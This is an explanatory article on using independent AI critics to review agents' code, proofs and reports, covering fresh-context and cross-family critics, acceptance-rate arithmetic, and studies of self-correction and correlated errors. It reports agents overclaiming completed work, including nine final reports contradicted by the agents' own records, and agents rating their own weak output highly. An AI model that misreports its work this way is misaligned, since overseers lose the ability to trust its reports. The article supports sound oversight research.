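# Independent critics and adversarial review of AI agents' work

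## What an independent critic is

An independent critic is an AI agent that examines work by another agent, or by another session of the same agent, and reports its faults before anyone accepts the work. Developers use these critics because agents that write code, proofs or reports often say they have finished when part of the job is missing.

*Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, gives an invented example. A program serves several client organisations, or tenants, and keeps a cache (a store of recent results for reuse). One tenant's cache entries are leaking to another. A programmer asks an agent to fix the cache key, the label the program uses to look up each entry. The agent edits the code, adds a test, runs the whole test suite, which passes, and replies that the fix is correct. A second agent then reads the change and reports that when two tenants each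 have a user with the same id number, both still get the same entry, because the key doesn't include the tenant's identity.

*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar real case, in which an agent worked on Django, a framework for building websites in Python. The task was to make a database filter reject any value other than true or false. The agent added a line that rejects anything not in the pair True and False, and wrote a test for it. But Python treats the integer 1 as equal to True, so 1 still gets through. A hidden test, not a reviewer, exposed the gap. Of 154 recorded attempts by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 101 failed the official tests, 76 of them because the agent left something out, such as a branch or a check. CNCF's *Benchmarking AI agent retrieval strategies on Kubernetes bug fixes* (2026) describes a similar omission in Kubernetes, a widely used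 system for running software across many machines, where an agent repaired one sorting routine and missed a second.

### Agents and their records

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An agent is a language model inside software, called the harness, that lets it act. The model writes a request to open a file, run a command or search the web, and the harness carries out the request with the matching tool and returns the result to the model as more text. The model's context is all the text available to it at a given step: the instructions, the files it has opened, the results so far and its own earlier reasoning.

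Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of things when the attempt ends. An AI travel agent may end its transcript by saying that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. An agent overclaims when its final report includes work that its own record shows it did not do. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, the records contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete.

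The author is the agent that produces the work, the critic or reviewer is the agent that examines it, and an attempt is one complete try at a task.

### The basic loop

One reason to add a critic is that models are better at repairing a fault they are told about than at noticing it themselves. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 changes that maintainers of open-source software had accepted and later had to repair. Five models fixed the later defect in 91.23 per cent of cases when it was described to them. Given only the original task, the same models both completed it and avoided the defect in just 19.91 per cent of attempts. Part of that gap comes from attempts that failed the original task, but the models also passed only 27.59 per cent of the tests for the later defect. So a critic that points out a real fault has a good chance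 of getting it fixed, though these results don't show whether a critic can find the fault.

The author submits an attempt. The harness passes it to the critic, together with the task and the standard the work must meet, and the critic returns a list of findings. The author then revises the work, and a person or a fixed rule determines whether it is accepted, rejected or sent through the loop again.

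In the procedure UT Austin teaches, the harness first records the exact change under review, so it is clear which version the findings concern. The critic has read-only access to the code. Each finding gives a location, a failure, a required action and a severity, from "blocker" down to "nit". The author must answer every finding exactly once, by changing the work, pushing back with evidence, promising to investigate or, for minor findings, acknowledging it. In the cache example, the author adds the tenant's identity to the key and writes a test in which two tenants share a user id.

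Developers disagree about when a critic should stop reviewing. *Meet Jules' sharpest critic and most valuable ally* (Korevec, Hassen and Zhang, 2025) describes the loop inside Jules, Google's coding agent. The critic flags faults without fixing them, Jules revises, and the critic reviews the work again until it has nothing left to flag. UT Austin lists that stopping rule among the common misunderstandings. Its own procedure caps the number of rounds, and if a blocker remains after the last one, a person receives the exact point of disagreement. The caution seems right, since a critic may stop flagging faults because the work is sound or because it has missed something. Guo and colleagues let the critic answer "uncertain" as well as "accept" or "reject", which at least keeps doubt from being recorded as approval.

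An engineer at Anthropic, writing in 2026 about agents that build whole applications over several hours, had the author and critic agree on what "done" would mean for each chunk of work before the author wrote any code. One chunk, a level editor for a video game, had 27 criteria for being done. The critic then clicked through the running program as a user would, and sent the chunk back if it scored low on any one of several qualities, including functionality.

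### Four meanings of "independent"

People who build AI review systems use the word "independent" loosely. In *SecProbe* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, GPT-5.6 Luna judges each repair twice. The two judgments count as independent because neither call has access to the other's answer, but both use the same model, rubric, reference solution and test results. The word has four meanings that need to be distinguished.

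The weakest kind of independent critic is the same session that wrote the code, told to act as a strict reviewer with all its earlier reasoning still in context. UT Austin objects that the session's original diagnosis anchors its review, so a session that has misdiagnosed the bug is likely to check only whether it carried out its plan. The engineer at Anthropic also found that agents asked to evaluate their own output tend to praise it confidently, even where a person would find it plainly mediocre.

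A critic with a fresh context uses the same model as the author but doesn't see the author's reasoning. It gets the task and the work, and has to judge for itself whether the work satisfies the task. In the Anthropic engineer's experience, a separate critic was still lenient towards text from a language model, but it was far easier to make the critic sceptical through instructions than to make an author critical of its own work that way. This is one developer's account of one system, without a controlled comparison.

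People use a critic from a different model family in the hope that its different training will keep it from sharing the author's blind spots. A family here means one developer's models that share training data or methods, though definitions vary between studies. Changing the family does not give the critic a fresh context. If someone gives Claude, Anthropic's model, the full transcript of a session with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asks whether it agrees with the diagnosis, Codex's reasoning can still anchor Claude's judgment.

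A critic can also use evidence from outside any model, such as a test, a program run, a formal proof check or a database query. Guo and colleagues sort what a critic may receive by how far anyone has checked it. Testimony is the agent's own text, including test output in its record. Structured evidence is material the review software has selected and arranged but not verified. Grounded evidence comes from a check that the review process ran itself. Even when evidence is grounded, a model may have chosen what to check. The agent that wrote the Django patch also wrote its own test, which let the integer 1 through. Guo and colleagues therefore have a separate generator write the tests, and they keep a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code because the required behaviour is missing.

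### False acceptance and false alarm

A critic can pass work that is wrong (a false acceptance) or report a fault that is not there (a false alarm). The Anthropic engineer saw early versions of the critic make false acceptances by finding genuine problems, reasoning that they were minor, and approving the work. Guo and colleagues found false alarms when they showed small models the official test results for correct patches. In every wrongful rejection they audited, the critic wrote that the tests had failed, although the results it cited recorded a pass.

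When the critic has to give a verdict, two rates measure these errors: P(accept | defective), the share of defective work it accepts, and P(reject | acceptable), the share of acceptable work it rejects. Both are needed, because a critic that rejects everything never accepts a defect. Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as a critic on 11 defective and 21 acceptable patches. When it saw only the patch, it caught 27 per cent of the defective patches and rejected almost none of the acceptable ones. With structured but unchecked evidence, it caught 91 per cent but also rejected 86 per cent of the acceptable patches, so about 18 of its 28 rejections were wrong. How far a user can trust accepted work also depends on how often the author is right to begin with, so some researchers prefer verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the share the author gets right unaided.

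Papers use the term "false positive" for two different errors. In code review, a positive is a reported bug, so a false positive is a false alarm. Patel and colleagues use the term this way when they cite RepoAudit, a bug-finding agent with 40 true positives at 78.43 per cent precision, which means 40 of its 51 reports were real bugs. In work on verifiers, which are models that judge whether an answer is correct, a positive is usually an answer that passes. A false positive is then a false acceptance, and a low false positive rate means that little wrong work gets through.

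### Origins

The idea of having AI systems criticise one another entered AI safety as a way to help people judge work that is too hard for them to check. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and the agents learn it by self-play, competing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

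Irving and colleagues give an example of how a weak judge could settle a hard question. Suppose an agent states how many prime numbers there are below a very large number, and gives a count for each half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The opponent points to that half, the first agent splits it again, and the two continue until a single number remains, which the judge can test for primality. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time can check answers to problems in the class NP, while optimal debate lets the same judge decide problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, not as a prediction about human judges.

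The proposals of 2023 were more modest and needed no training. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model writes a draft, gives specific feedback on it and revises it, for up to four rounds. The feedback step receives only the task and the current draft, so it is closer to a fresh context than the name suggests. The revision step also receives all the earlier drafts and comments. The method worked poorly on mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the problems was that everything looked good.

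*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) carries criticism from one attempt to the next. An actor tries the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and a third component turns the score and the record of the attempt into a written lesson. The actor starts its next attempt with the last few lessons in memory. The score can come from the environment, hand-written rules or a model's own judgment, so the design can run with or without outside evidence.

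In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own. They usually used three copies and two rounds, and the copies almost always converged on one answer. The procedure shares its name with the debate of 2018 but has no judge or winner, and the agents work towards agreement. Du and colleagues remarked that the models were rather "agreeable", and that prompts which made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

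### Five views and three disputed questions

Researchers and developers now hold five main views of what makes review work. Advocates of a separate critic think most of the benefit comes from a fresh context, because the author's own reasoning makes the fault harder to see. Advocates of family-disjoint review, in which no critic comes from the author's model family, reply that models with shared training overlook the same things. Designers of tournaments judge several attempts at one task in pairs, because they think comparing two attempts is easier than grading one. Others train authors and critics against each other, so that the critic learns to find faults and the author learns to avoid them. Sceptics would rather spend the money on more attempts, votes among them, and executable checks, which are tests, program runs or proof checks whose results do not depend on a model's opinion.

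They disagree on three questions. The first is whether agents make good use of criticism. When Patel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review its own patches, it avoided more of the later defects but completed fewer of the original tasks. The second is whether review reduces false claims of completion, or whether the agent that did the work keeps making them with a reviewer's approval. The third is whether agreement among reviewers shows that work is correct, since several critics can make the same mistake.

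## The case for a separate critic with a fresh context

The critic has an easier job than the author, who must get every branch of the program right, because a single failing input proves the program wrong. In the cache example, the author had to choose a key that works for every pair of tenants, and the critic only had to find one pair whose users share an id number. Anyone can then run the program on that pair and watch it fail, so a real fault is also easy to confirm.

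Advocates of a fresh context add that the author's diagnosis can't anchor a critic that has never seen it. Such a critic also has less to read, which helps because models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, puts a typical working session at more than 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and a review session at about 5,000.

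The critic's advantage shrinks as the work gets better. Suppose a critic notices any given fault with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one fault in work that has five, but only a 30 per cent chance in work that has one. If the work has no faults, the critic's job is about as hard as the author's, because it has to make sure that every branch is right. A specific, confirmed finding is therefore much better evidence than an approval.

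### What a critic's approval is worth

Let p be the probability that the author's work is right, a the rate at which the critic accepts right work, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong work. Of all attempts, a share pa is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted work that is right is therefore

pa / (pa + (1 − p)f).

If an author gets 40 of 100 attempts right, a critic that accepts 90 per cent of correct work will accept 36 of those 40. If the critic also accepts 30 per cent of wrong work, it will accept 18 of the 60 wrong attempts, so 36 of the 54 attempts it accepts, or 67 per cent, will be right. If it instead accepts 80 per cent of wrong work, it will accept 48 wrong attempts, and only 43 per cent of the attempts it accepts will be right.

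Verifier gain is the accepted share that is right minus p, so the first critic has a gain of 27 percentage points and the second a gain of 3. With a little algebra the gain becomes

p(1 − p)(a − f) / (pa + (1 − p)f).

The gain is positive only when a is larger than f. A critic that accepts everything, or decides by tossing a coin, has a gain of zero, however detailed its comments. The gain shrinks as the author's accuracy approaches 100 per cent. A critic that adds 27 percentage points for an author who is right 40 per cent of the time adds only 6 for one who is right 90 per cent of the time.

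Verifier gain doesn't count the correct work that a critic rejects. For an author who is right 40 per cent of the time, the error rates of the GPT-4.1 critic that Guo and colleagues tested imply that about half of the patches it accepted would be right, with or without the unchecked evidence. With that evidence, however, the critic would also reject most of the correct patches.

After a rejection, the author usually tries again. If each attempt is independent and has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the better of the two critics above ends up accepting correct work on 67 per cent of tasks, after an average of about 1.9 attempts. On a task that the author gets right only 5 per cent of the time, the same critic ends up accepting correct work just 14 per cent of the time, because nearly all the work it reviews is wrong.

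### Do fresh sessions find more faults?

Song tested the fresh-context claim. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks, each with five planted errors. One function meant to count working days, for example, also counted Saturdays. The same model then reviewed each piece in four ways: in the session that had written it, again in that session with the first review visible, in a fresh session that also saw the original request, and in a fresh session that saw only the piece. Song ran each condition three times per piece, for 360 reviews in all.

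The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of a critic's findings that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the critic finds.

The first version of the paper reported that a fresh session beats a single review by the author's own session, with a p-value of 0.008. (The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good.) That p-value comes from the first run alone, in which the fresh session scored 37.2 per cent and the author's session 25.7. In the second run the author's session scored higher, 28.6 to 25.0. Song later discovered that 92 per cent of the findings in the third run of the author's session appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. Song dropped that run because the findings might not be genuine model output. The averages are now 28.6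 per cent for the fresh session and 27.1 for the author's, with a p-value of 0.26. Including the dropped run would lower the p-value to 0.043, so the claim of an advantage depends on records that nobody can verify.

The fresh session did clearly beat a *second* review in the author's session, which scored 21.7 per cent (p = 0.004). Even this comparison has a flaw, since the author's session reviewed in Korean and the fresh session in English. Song now advises only that anyone who wants a second review should run it in a fresh session. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up using the same records, also finds no significant advantage over a single review in the author's session. However, pairing a fresh Claude session with another developer's model found more of the planted errors than two fresh Claude sessions did.

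The fresh session that saw both the original request and the piece scored 23.8 per cent, below the one that saw only the piece, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, showing a critic the request lowers its score, but a critic that doesn't know the task can't tell that a required feature is missing. Omissions accounted for most of the failures that Guo and colleagues recorded.

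A fresh session reviewed the draft of Song's own paper and found 15 errors. Another session, assigned to check the references, found wrong or invented author names in 7 of the 15 entries. The first published version still included the claim that the ranking of the four methods held in all three runs, which the paper's data contradicted.

A second round of review can find more errors but add enough false alarms to make the results worse overall. Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested a second round on the same 30 pieces. After a first review, the critic wrote questions, a separate session answered them, and a new critic reviewed the piece with the questions and answers in view. Recall rose from 53 to 61 per cent, but the average number of false alarms per piece rose from 5.2 to 8.5, so F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. The second round found about one new planted error for every nine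 new false alarms. In a pilot, some critics criticised the answers instead of the piece, and an instruction to ignore the answers only partly fixed this.

Two separate fresh reviews did worse still, with a combined F1 of 0.263. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, which counts a finding against precision if it repeats an error that another finding has already matched, and two independent critics often repeat each other. Leaving out the duplicates would raise precision to about 34 per cent for one review and 24 per cent for two, so the single review would still lead. Whether one review is best depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm. The question-and-answer round found at least one new planted error in half of the pieces, which could justify many false alarms in software where a missed bug is dangerous.

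These scores are also rough. A finding that matches no planted error counts as a false alarm, even if it describes a real fault. The recall of a single fresh review also rose from 27 per cent in the first experiment to 53 per cent in this one. Song attributes the higher scores to better software for matching findings to errors, but the critics in the later experiment also reported twice as many findings per piece, which a change in matching can't explain.

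### The same error as the model's own and as someone else's

Song's comparison changed the amount of text in the context, the visible reasoning and the language of the review at the same time. Other researchers have kept the faulty text the same and changed only where it appears.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put an error such as "the answer is 3", in reply to a question about 1 + 1, either into the model's own reply or into the user's message, and let the model continue. Tsui defines the blind spot as

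1 − P(right answer | error in own reply) / P(right answer | error in user's message).

The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, meaning that for every 100 times a model recovered from an error in the user's message, it recovered only about 35 times from the same error in its own reply. The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Tsui traces the problem to training data, because ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no cases of speakers correcting themselves.

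The effect was much smaller on natural errors. Tsui took errors that models had made and failed to correct, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of them. A critic with explicit instructions to look for faults might do better. But this result suggests that a model with a fresh context will still miss most of the errors in its own work, perhaps because it lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

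Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, ran a related test on agents. An agent's harness labels each piece of text in the context as the model's own thought, a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. Chen and colleagues inserted a false step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into the model's thoughts and asked the model to audit its reasoning. They then repeated the test with a copy of the claim under one of the other labels. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, the model identified the claim as wrong significantly more often under at least one of these labels, by 23 to 93 percentage points. For Llama-3.3-70B on arithmetic, labelling the claim as a stored memory raised the rate from zero to 87 per cent.

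Repeating the claim inside the model's thoughts barely helped, so the improvement did not come from repetition. Warnings that earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help either. Chen and colleagues tested each combination on only 30 tasks, which they had chosen because the model had already failed to correct the error unprompted. Models that were already good at auditing themselves gained little.

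The final answers hardly changed, and the models often recalculated the right answer without mentioning the false step. That makes the finding less important for an author working alone, but it still matters a great deal for a critic, whose job is to name the fault so that someone else can act on it. The result also suggests that, instead of starting a fresh session, the harness could use fewer resources by handing the work back to the same session as if it came from outside. However, the author's original diagnosis would still be in the context, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether it would continue to mislead the model.

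The test on code most closely resembles real review. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models rate a working patch above a failing one. The score (AUROC) was 0.99 when models judged patches in a fresh context, 0.92 when they did so later in the conversation that had produced them, and 0.89 when they wrote and judged a patch in the same reply. So a fresh context improves a model's judgment of its own code, and the author's leniency raises the ratings of failing patches most. The three experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism behind the view than Song's are for its practical value.

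### Three designs

In Google's Jules, a critic reads the finished patch and its description in one pass and gives an overall judgment, and Jules revises the patch before the user sees it. Korevec and colleagues say the critic is supposed to consider what the code is for, whereas a linter applies fixed rules. The critic might flag a change that runs but silently drops a required field, or one that gives correct results much more slowly than necessary. The August 2025 version could not use tools, so it judged the code without running it. The announcement gives no figures for how many faults the critic caught.

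In the Anthropic engineer's system, a planning agent first expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A building agent and a critic then work through the specification chunk by chunk, exchanging files instead of sharing a conversation. The critic tries out the running program and checks the database behind it. The engineer tuned the critic over several rounds by reading its logs, finding judgments that a person would not have made, and rewriting its instructions.

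In one comparison, a single agent and the full system each built a tool for making video games. The single agent's game looked finished but did not respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, though it had a wall that the player couldn't get past. It cost more than 20 times as much to build. The full system had a planner, a design guide and far more computing time as well as an evaluator, so the improvement can't all be credited to the evaluator.

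When Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer had the evaluator review the program only at the end of the build instead of after every chunk. The evaluator had become "unnecessary overhead" on tasks that the new model could do reliably alone. This is consistent with the arithmetic of verifier gain, since there is little left to gain when p is close to one. The evaluator still helped on harder parts. In a music program that took about four hours and 124 dollars to build, it found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

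In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), one agent writes the code, a second reviews it, and a third, called the critic, audits the review and can challenge it. The reviewer answers, and the two continue for up to five rounds while the code stays unchanged. The first agent edits the code only after they have settled on a review, and the procedure then repeats on the new version. The work is finished when the reviewer and critic agree at once that nothing is wrong.

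Qiu and Gill compared this with simpler methods on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, 57 of them hard, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role. The simpler methods included Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, and MARS, in which three reviewers judge the code separately and a fourth agent combines their verdicts.

| Method | Agents | Problems solved | Hard problems solved (of 57) |
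|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no review | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One separate reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two separate reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

In the third row, a separate reviewer followed by one revision solved only one more hard problem than no review, which counts against the simplest version of the fresh-critic view. Adversarial Review did better, but its lead over MARS is about five problems out of 105, which may be partly due to chance. Having fewer agents doesn't mean it uses less compute, because each agent can run many times on one problem. It can also revise the code repeatedly, while the setups with one or two reviewers revise it once, so the extra revisions may explain part of the gain.

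A second test left out the editing and compared the agents' reviews of 100 real code changes with human reviews. Adversarial Review came last, with an F1 of 0.457 against 0.495 to 0.503 for the others. The critic sometimes added speculation to the reviewer's doubts, and sometimes dropped a valid objection when the reviewer replied confidently. Qiu and Gill then instructed the critic to say whether its disagreement rested on specific code or was only a concern, and the reviewer to answer a concern by citing code that confirmed the fault or ruled it out. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the group. They had based the new instructions on failures in the same 100 changes, so the improvement would probably be smaller on new ones. They also report improvements over the baselines on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues.

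### Planted errors in scientific papers

All of these designs depend on how many faults a critic can find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured this on 30 recent papers, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. They made three faulty copies of each paper and normally planted four errors in each copy: one in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in what the paper claims about a cited work, and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the methods and the results. The 357 errors ranged from subtle (a changed sign on a minor term) to blatant (percentages that add up to more than 100). They used a fourth, clean copy to count false alarms. Three models from different developers decided whether each review had identified the planted errors.

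The two strongest of the 12 reviewers were Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, and GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt. Skepthical caught 70.6 per cent of the errors in astrophysics and 76.7 per cent in machine learning, while GPT-5.5 caught 61.3 and 81.1 per cent. Two small models that other groups had trained specifically to review papers caught less than 3 per cent in either field.

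None of these reviewers had written the papers, so a fresh context can't explain why their results differ so widely. The choice of model mattered most. With the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 60.5 per cent of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 36.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 11.9 per cent. A 978-line prompt raised Claude's rate to 53.3 per cent and Gemini's to 37.3 per cent, but barely changed GPT-5.5's.

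Tools helped where the model could not supply the answer from memory. When Claude could write and run its own checks, it caught 91.1 per cent of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 79.1 per cent with a similar prompt and no tools. Skepthical, which always retrieves and reads the cited papers, caught 46.7 per cent of the citation errors in that field, and no other system caught more than 26.7 per cent. This advantage disappeared in machine learning, where several systems that were not required to retrieve the cited papers caught between 57 and 60 per cent of the citation errors. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have better knowledge of the machine-learning literature.

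False-alarm rates were below 10 per cent for most systems, and mathematics was the main source of false alarms. A model inserted the errors on purpose, though, and authors' accidental mistakes may be harder or easier to find. For a paper with one inserted error, f in the acceptance formula is the share of such errors that the reviewer misses. In astrophysics, Skepthical missed 29 per cent, close to the better critic's 0.3 in the worked example. Gemini with the one-sentence prompt missed 88 per cent, so even with no false alarms, its approval would raise an author's chance of being right only from 40 per cent to about 43 per cent.

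## The case for a critic from a different model family

A critic with a fresh context can't see the author's reasoning, but if it runs on the same model, it has the same knowledge and gaps. That is probably why the models Tsui tested missed most of their own natural errors even when the errors appeared to be someone else's.

Advocates of family-disjoint review want the critic to come from a different model family than the author. Models from one developer learn from much of the same text and then go through similar further training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If one model writes a bug because it fails to account for Python treating the integer 1 as equal to True, another model from the same family may well miss the bug in review.

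### How a shared blind spot adds up

Suppose that three critics each miss 30 per cent of faults. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent. Now suppose that 20 per cent of faults are invisible to every model in the family. Each critic still misses 30 per cent overall, so it misses 10 of every 80 faults that the family can see, or 12.5 per cent. The share that all three miss is then

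0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202.

About 20 per cent of faults get past all three critics, more than seven times as many as if their misses were independent. Adding a fourth or even a tenth critic from the same family hardly changes the figure. If one critic from the family were paired with one from outside it that had the same miss rate, and their misses were independent, the two would together miss only 9 per cent of faults (0.3 × 0.3), fewer than any number of critics from the same family would.

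A sibling critic compares even less favorably when the author is also from its model family. Suppose the author's first draft has 100 faults and the author corrects the 70 it detects. Of the 30 that remain, 20 are faults that no model in the family can detect.

| Faults left in the work | Number | Found by a same-family critic | Found by an independent critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible to the author's family | 20 | 0 | 14 |
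| Visible to the family, but missed by the author | 10 | about 9 | 7 |
| Total | 30 | about 9 | 21 |

In this invented example, a critic from the author's own model family finds 70 per cent of faults in general but only 29 per cent of those in the author's finished work. A critic from a different family could be much weaker overall and still find more of the faults in that work. The example favours the outside critic, which is assumed to be as good overall as the same-family critic and to share none of that family's blind spot.

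### 37 models checking one another

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether the critic's model family matters. They used 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered questions from nine benchmarks: two sets of mathematics problems, Sudoku, logic puzzles, matrix multiplication, common-sense questions and three tests of academic knowledge. A critic then received each question with its answer, reasoned step by step, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. The prompt described the answer as a student's. A model checking its own answer received the same prompt, so no earlier conversation could bias it.

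Lu and colleagues compared models checking their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. They measured verifier gain, which is how much an author model improves if it can retry without limit until the critic accepts an answer.

Lu and colleagues tested whether verifier gain predicts the actual improvement in accuracy by pairing each of 12 smaller models with every model in the group, including itself. In each of the 144 pairs, the author answered a question repeatedly until the critic accepted an answer or the author had used ten attempts, in which case the last answer counted. The actual improvement followed the calculated gain, more closely with ten attempts than with three. A developer who knows the correct answers can therefore use a single round of checking to estimate how much a critic would improve accuracy.

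Models gained least from checking themselves, somewhat more from a critic in the same family, and most from a critic in another family. The best reasoning models in the group gained almost nothing from checking themselves.

Stronger models were more accurate critics overall, but they were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from other models in their family. They were slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families. To investigate the cause, Lu and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen, Alibaba's open models, before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant that reasons through problems. Post-training made the models much better at answering questions and better at judging other families' answers, but it also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers and reduced the gain from self-checking.

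One likely reason is that these models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "wait" and "let me check", and found them in 96 per cent of answers from the newer Qwen3 models but only 1 to 2 per cent of answers from the older Qwen2.5 and from Meta's Llama 3. A model that has already checked its answer has removed the errors it can detect, as the author did in the example with 30 remaining faults, so another check by the same model is left with errors it can't detect.

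Gains were also larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for questions about facts. A critic can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules, but it can't tell whether the author has a chemical fact right unless it knows that fact.

### What counts as a family

The results of Lu and colleagues are stronger evidence for using a dissimilar critic than for using one from another company. They count Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although Alibaba made both, and do the same with the base and post-trained versions of one model. Their "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained further on the output of DeepSeek's R1. Many of the cross-family pairs therefore share a developer or an underlying model.

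Lu and colleagues also measured directly how similar the models' solutions were. They used a separate program to convert each model's solutions into lists of numbers that represent their content, then compared the lists for each pair of models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more often the critic accepted the author's wrong answers, even when the models came from different families. Among cross-family pairs, greater similarity also meant a smaller gain.

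Part of the difference between self-checking and cross-family checking may come from the author's accuracy, which the averages don't hold fixed. A critic with fixed error rates adds less when the author is nearly always right. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong author, whereas many of the authors it checks from other families are weaker and have more room to improve. The rise in false acceptance is harder to explain this way because that rate counts only wrong answers, although a strong author's wrong answers may be more convincing.

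The experiments also used short questions with known answers, and the models were far smaller than the ones that now write most agents' code. An agent's patch may touch many files and leave out something that no question covered. The results don't show how large the cross-family advantage would be for such patches.

### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, the average pair agreed 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed 42 per cent of the time, where chance would give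 13 per cent because most questions have ten options.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the models had nothing in common, because question writers often include one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. If most of it came from the models' training, we would expect models from the same company to agree much more than models from different companies. After Kim and colleagues controlled for the models' accuracy and other features, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more on HELM and 6.6 points more on Hugging Face. A shared base architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face.

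On HELM, how often two models agreed on wrong answers depended more on their accuracy than on whether they came from the same company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the difference was about 5 points. So more accurate models tend to share their remaining mistakes, even when they come from different companies.

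Models from different companies can also be closely related. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement of a direct link between the two models. A user who chose Palmyra as an independent critic of text-unicorn would have been using something close to a second copy of it.

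This is compatible with the evidence that stronger models make better critics of other families, because a strong critic can be more likely to repeat the author's answer when both are wrong, yet be wrong less often. Suppose an author gets 30 questions wrong. A strong critic might get 10 of those wrong and repeat the author's answer on 8, an agreement rate of 80 per cent on the questions both get wrong. A weak critic might get 20 wrong and repeat the author's answer on 10, an agreement rate of 50 per cent. If each critic accepts answers that match its own, the strong one accepts 8 wrong answers and the weak one accepts 10.

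Overlap between families' blind spots still reduces the benefit of an outsider. In the example with 30 remaining faults, suppose that half of the author's blind spot is common to all families, and that the outsider still misses 30 per cent of faults overall. The outsider then finds about 16 of the 30, down from 21, while the sibling still finds about 9. Adding more families would not uncover the 10 faults that every family misses.

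The overlap can be very large in specialised fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. In software, a lone critic can overcome a wrong majority by producing an input that makes the program fail. A point of law can't be tested this way, so the user has to decide whether to believe the dissenter.

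### Blind spots and favouritism

A critic from the author's model family might also notice a fault and excuse it, or prefer the work because it resembles its own. This favouritism needs different remedies from a blind spot. A harness could reduce it by asking the critic for specific failures instead of an overall opinion, or by combining the ratings of several judges. But more specific instructions may not help if the critic lacks the knowledge to recognise a fault.

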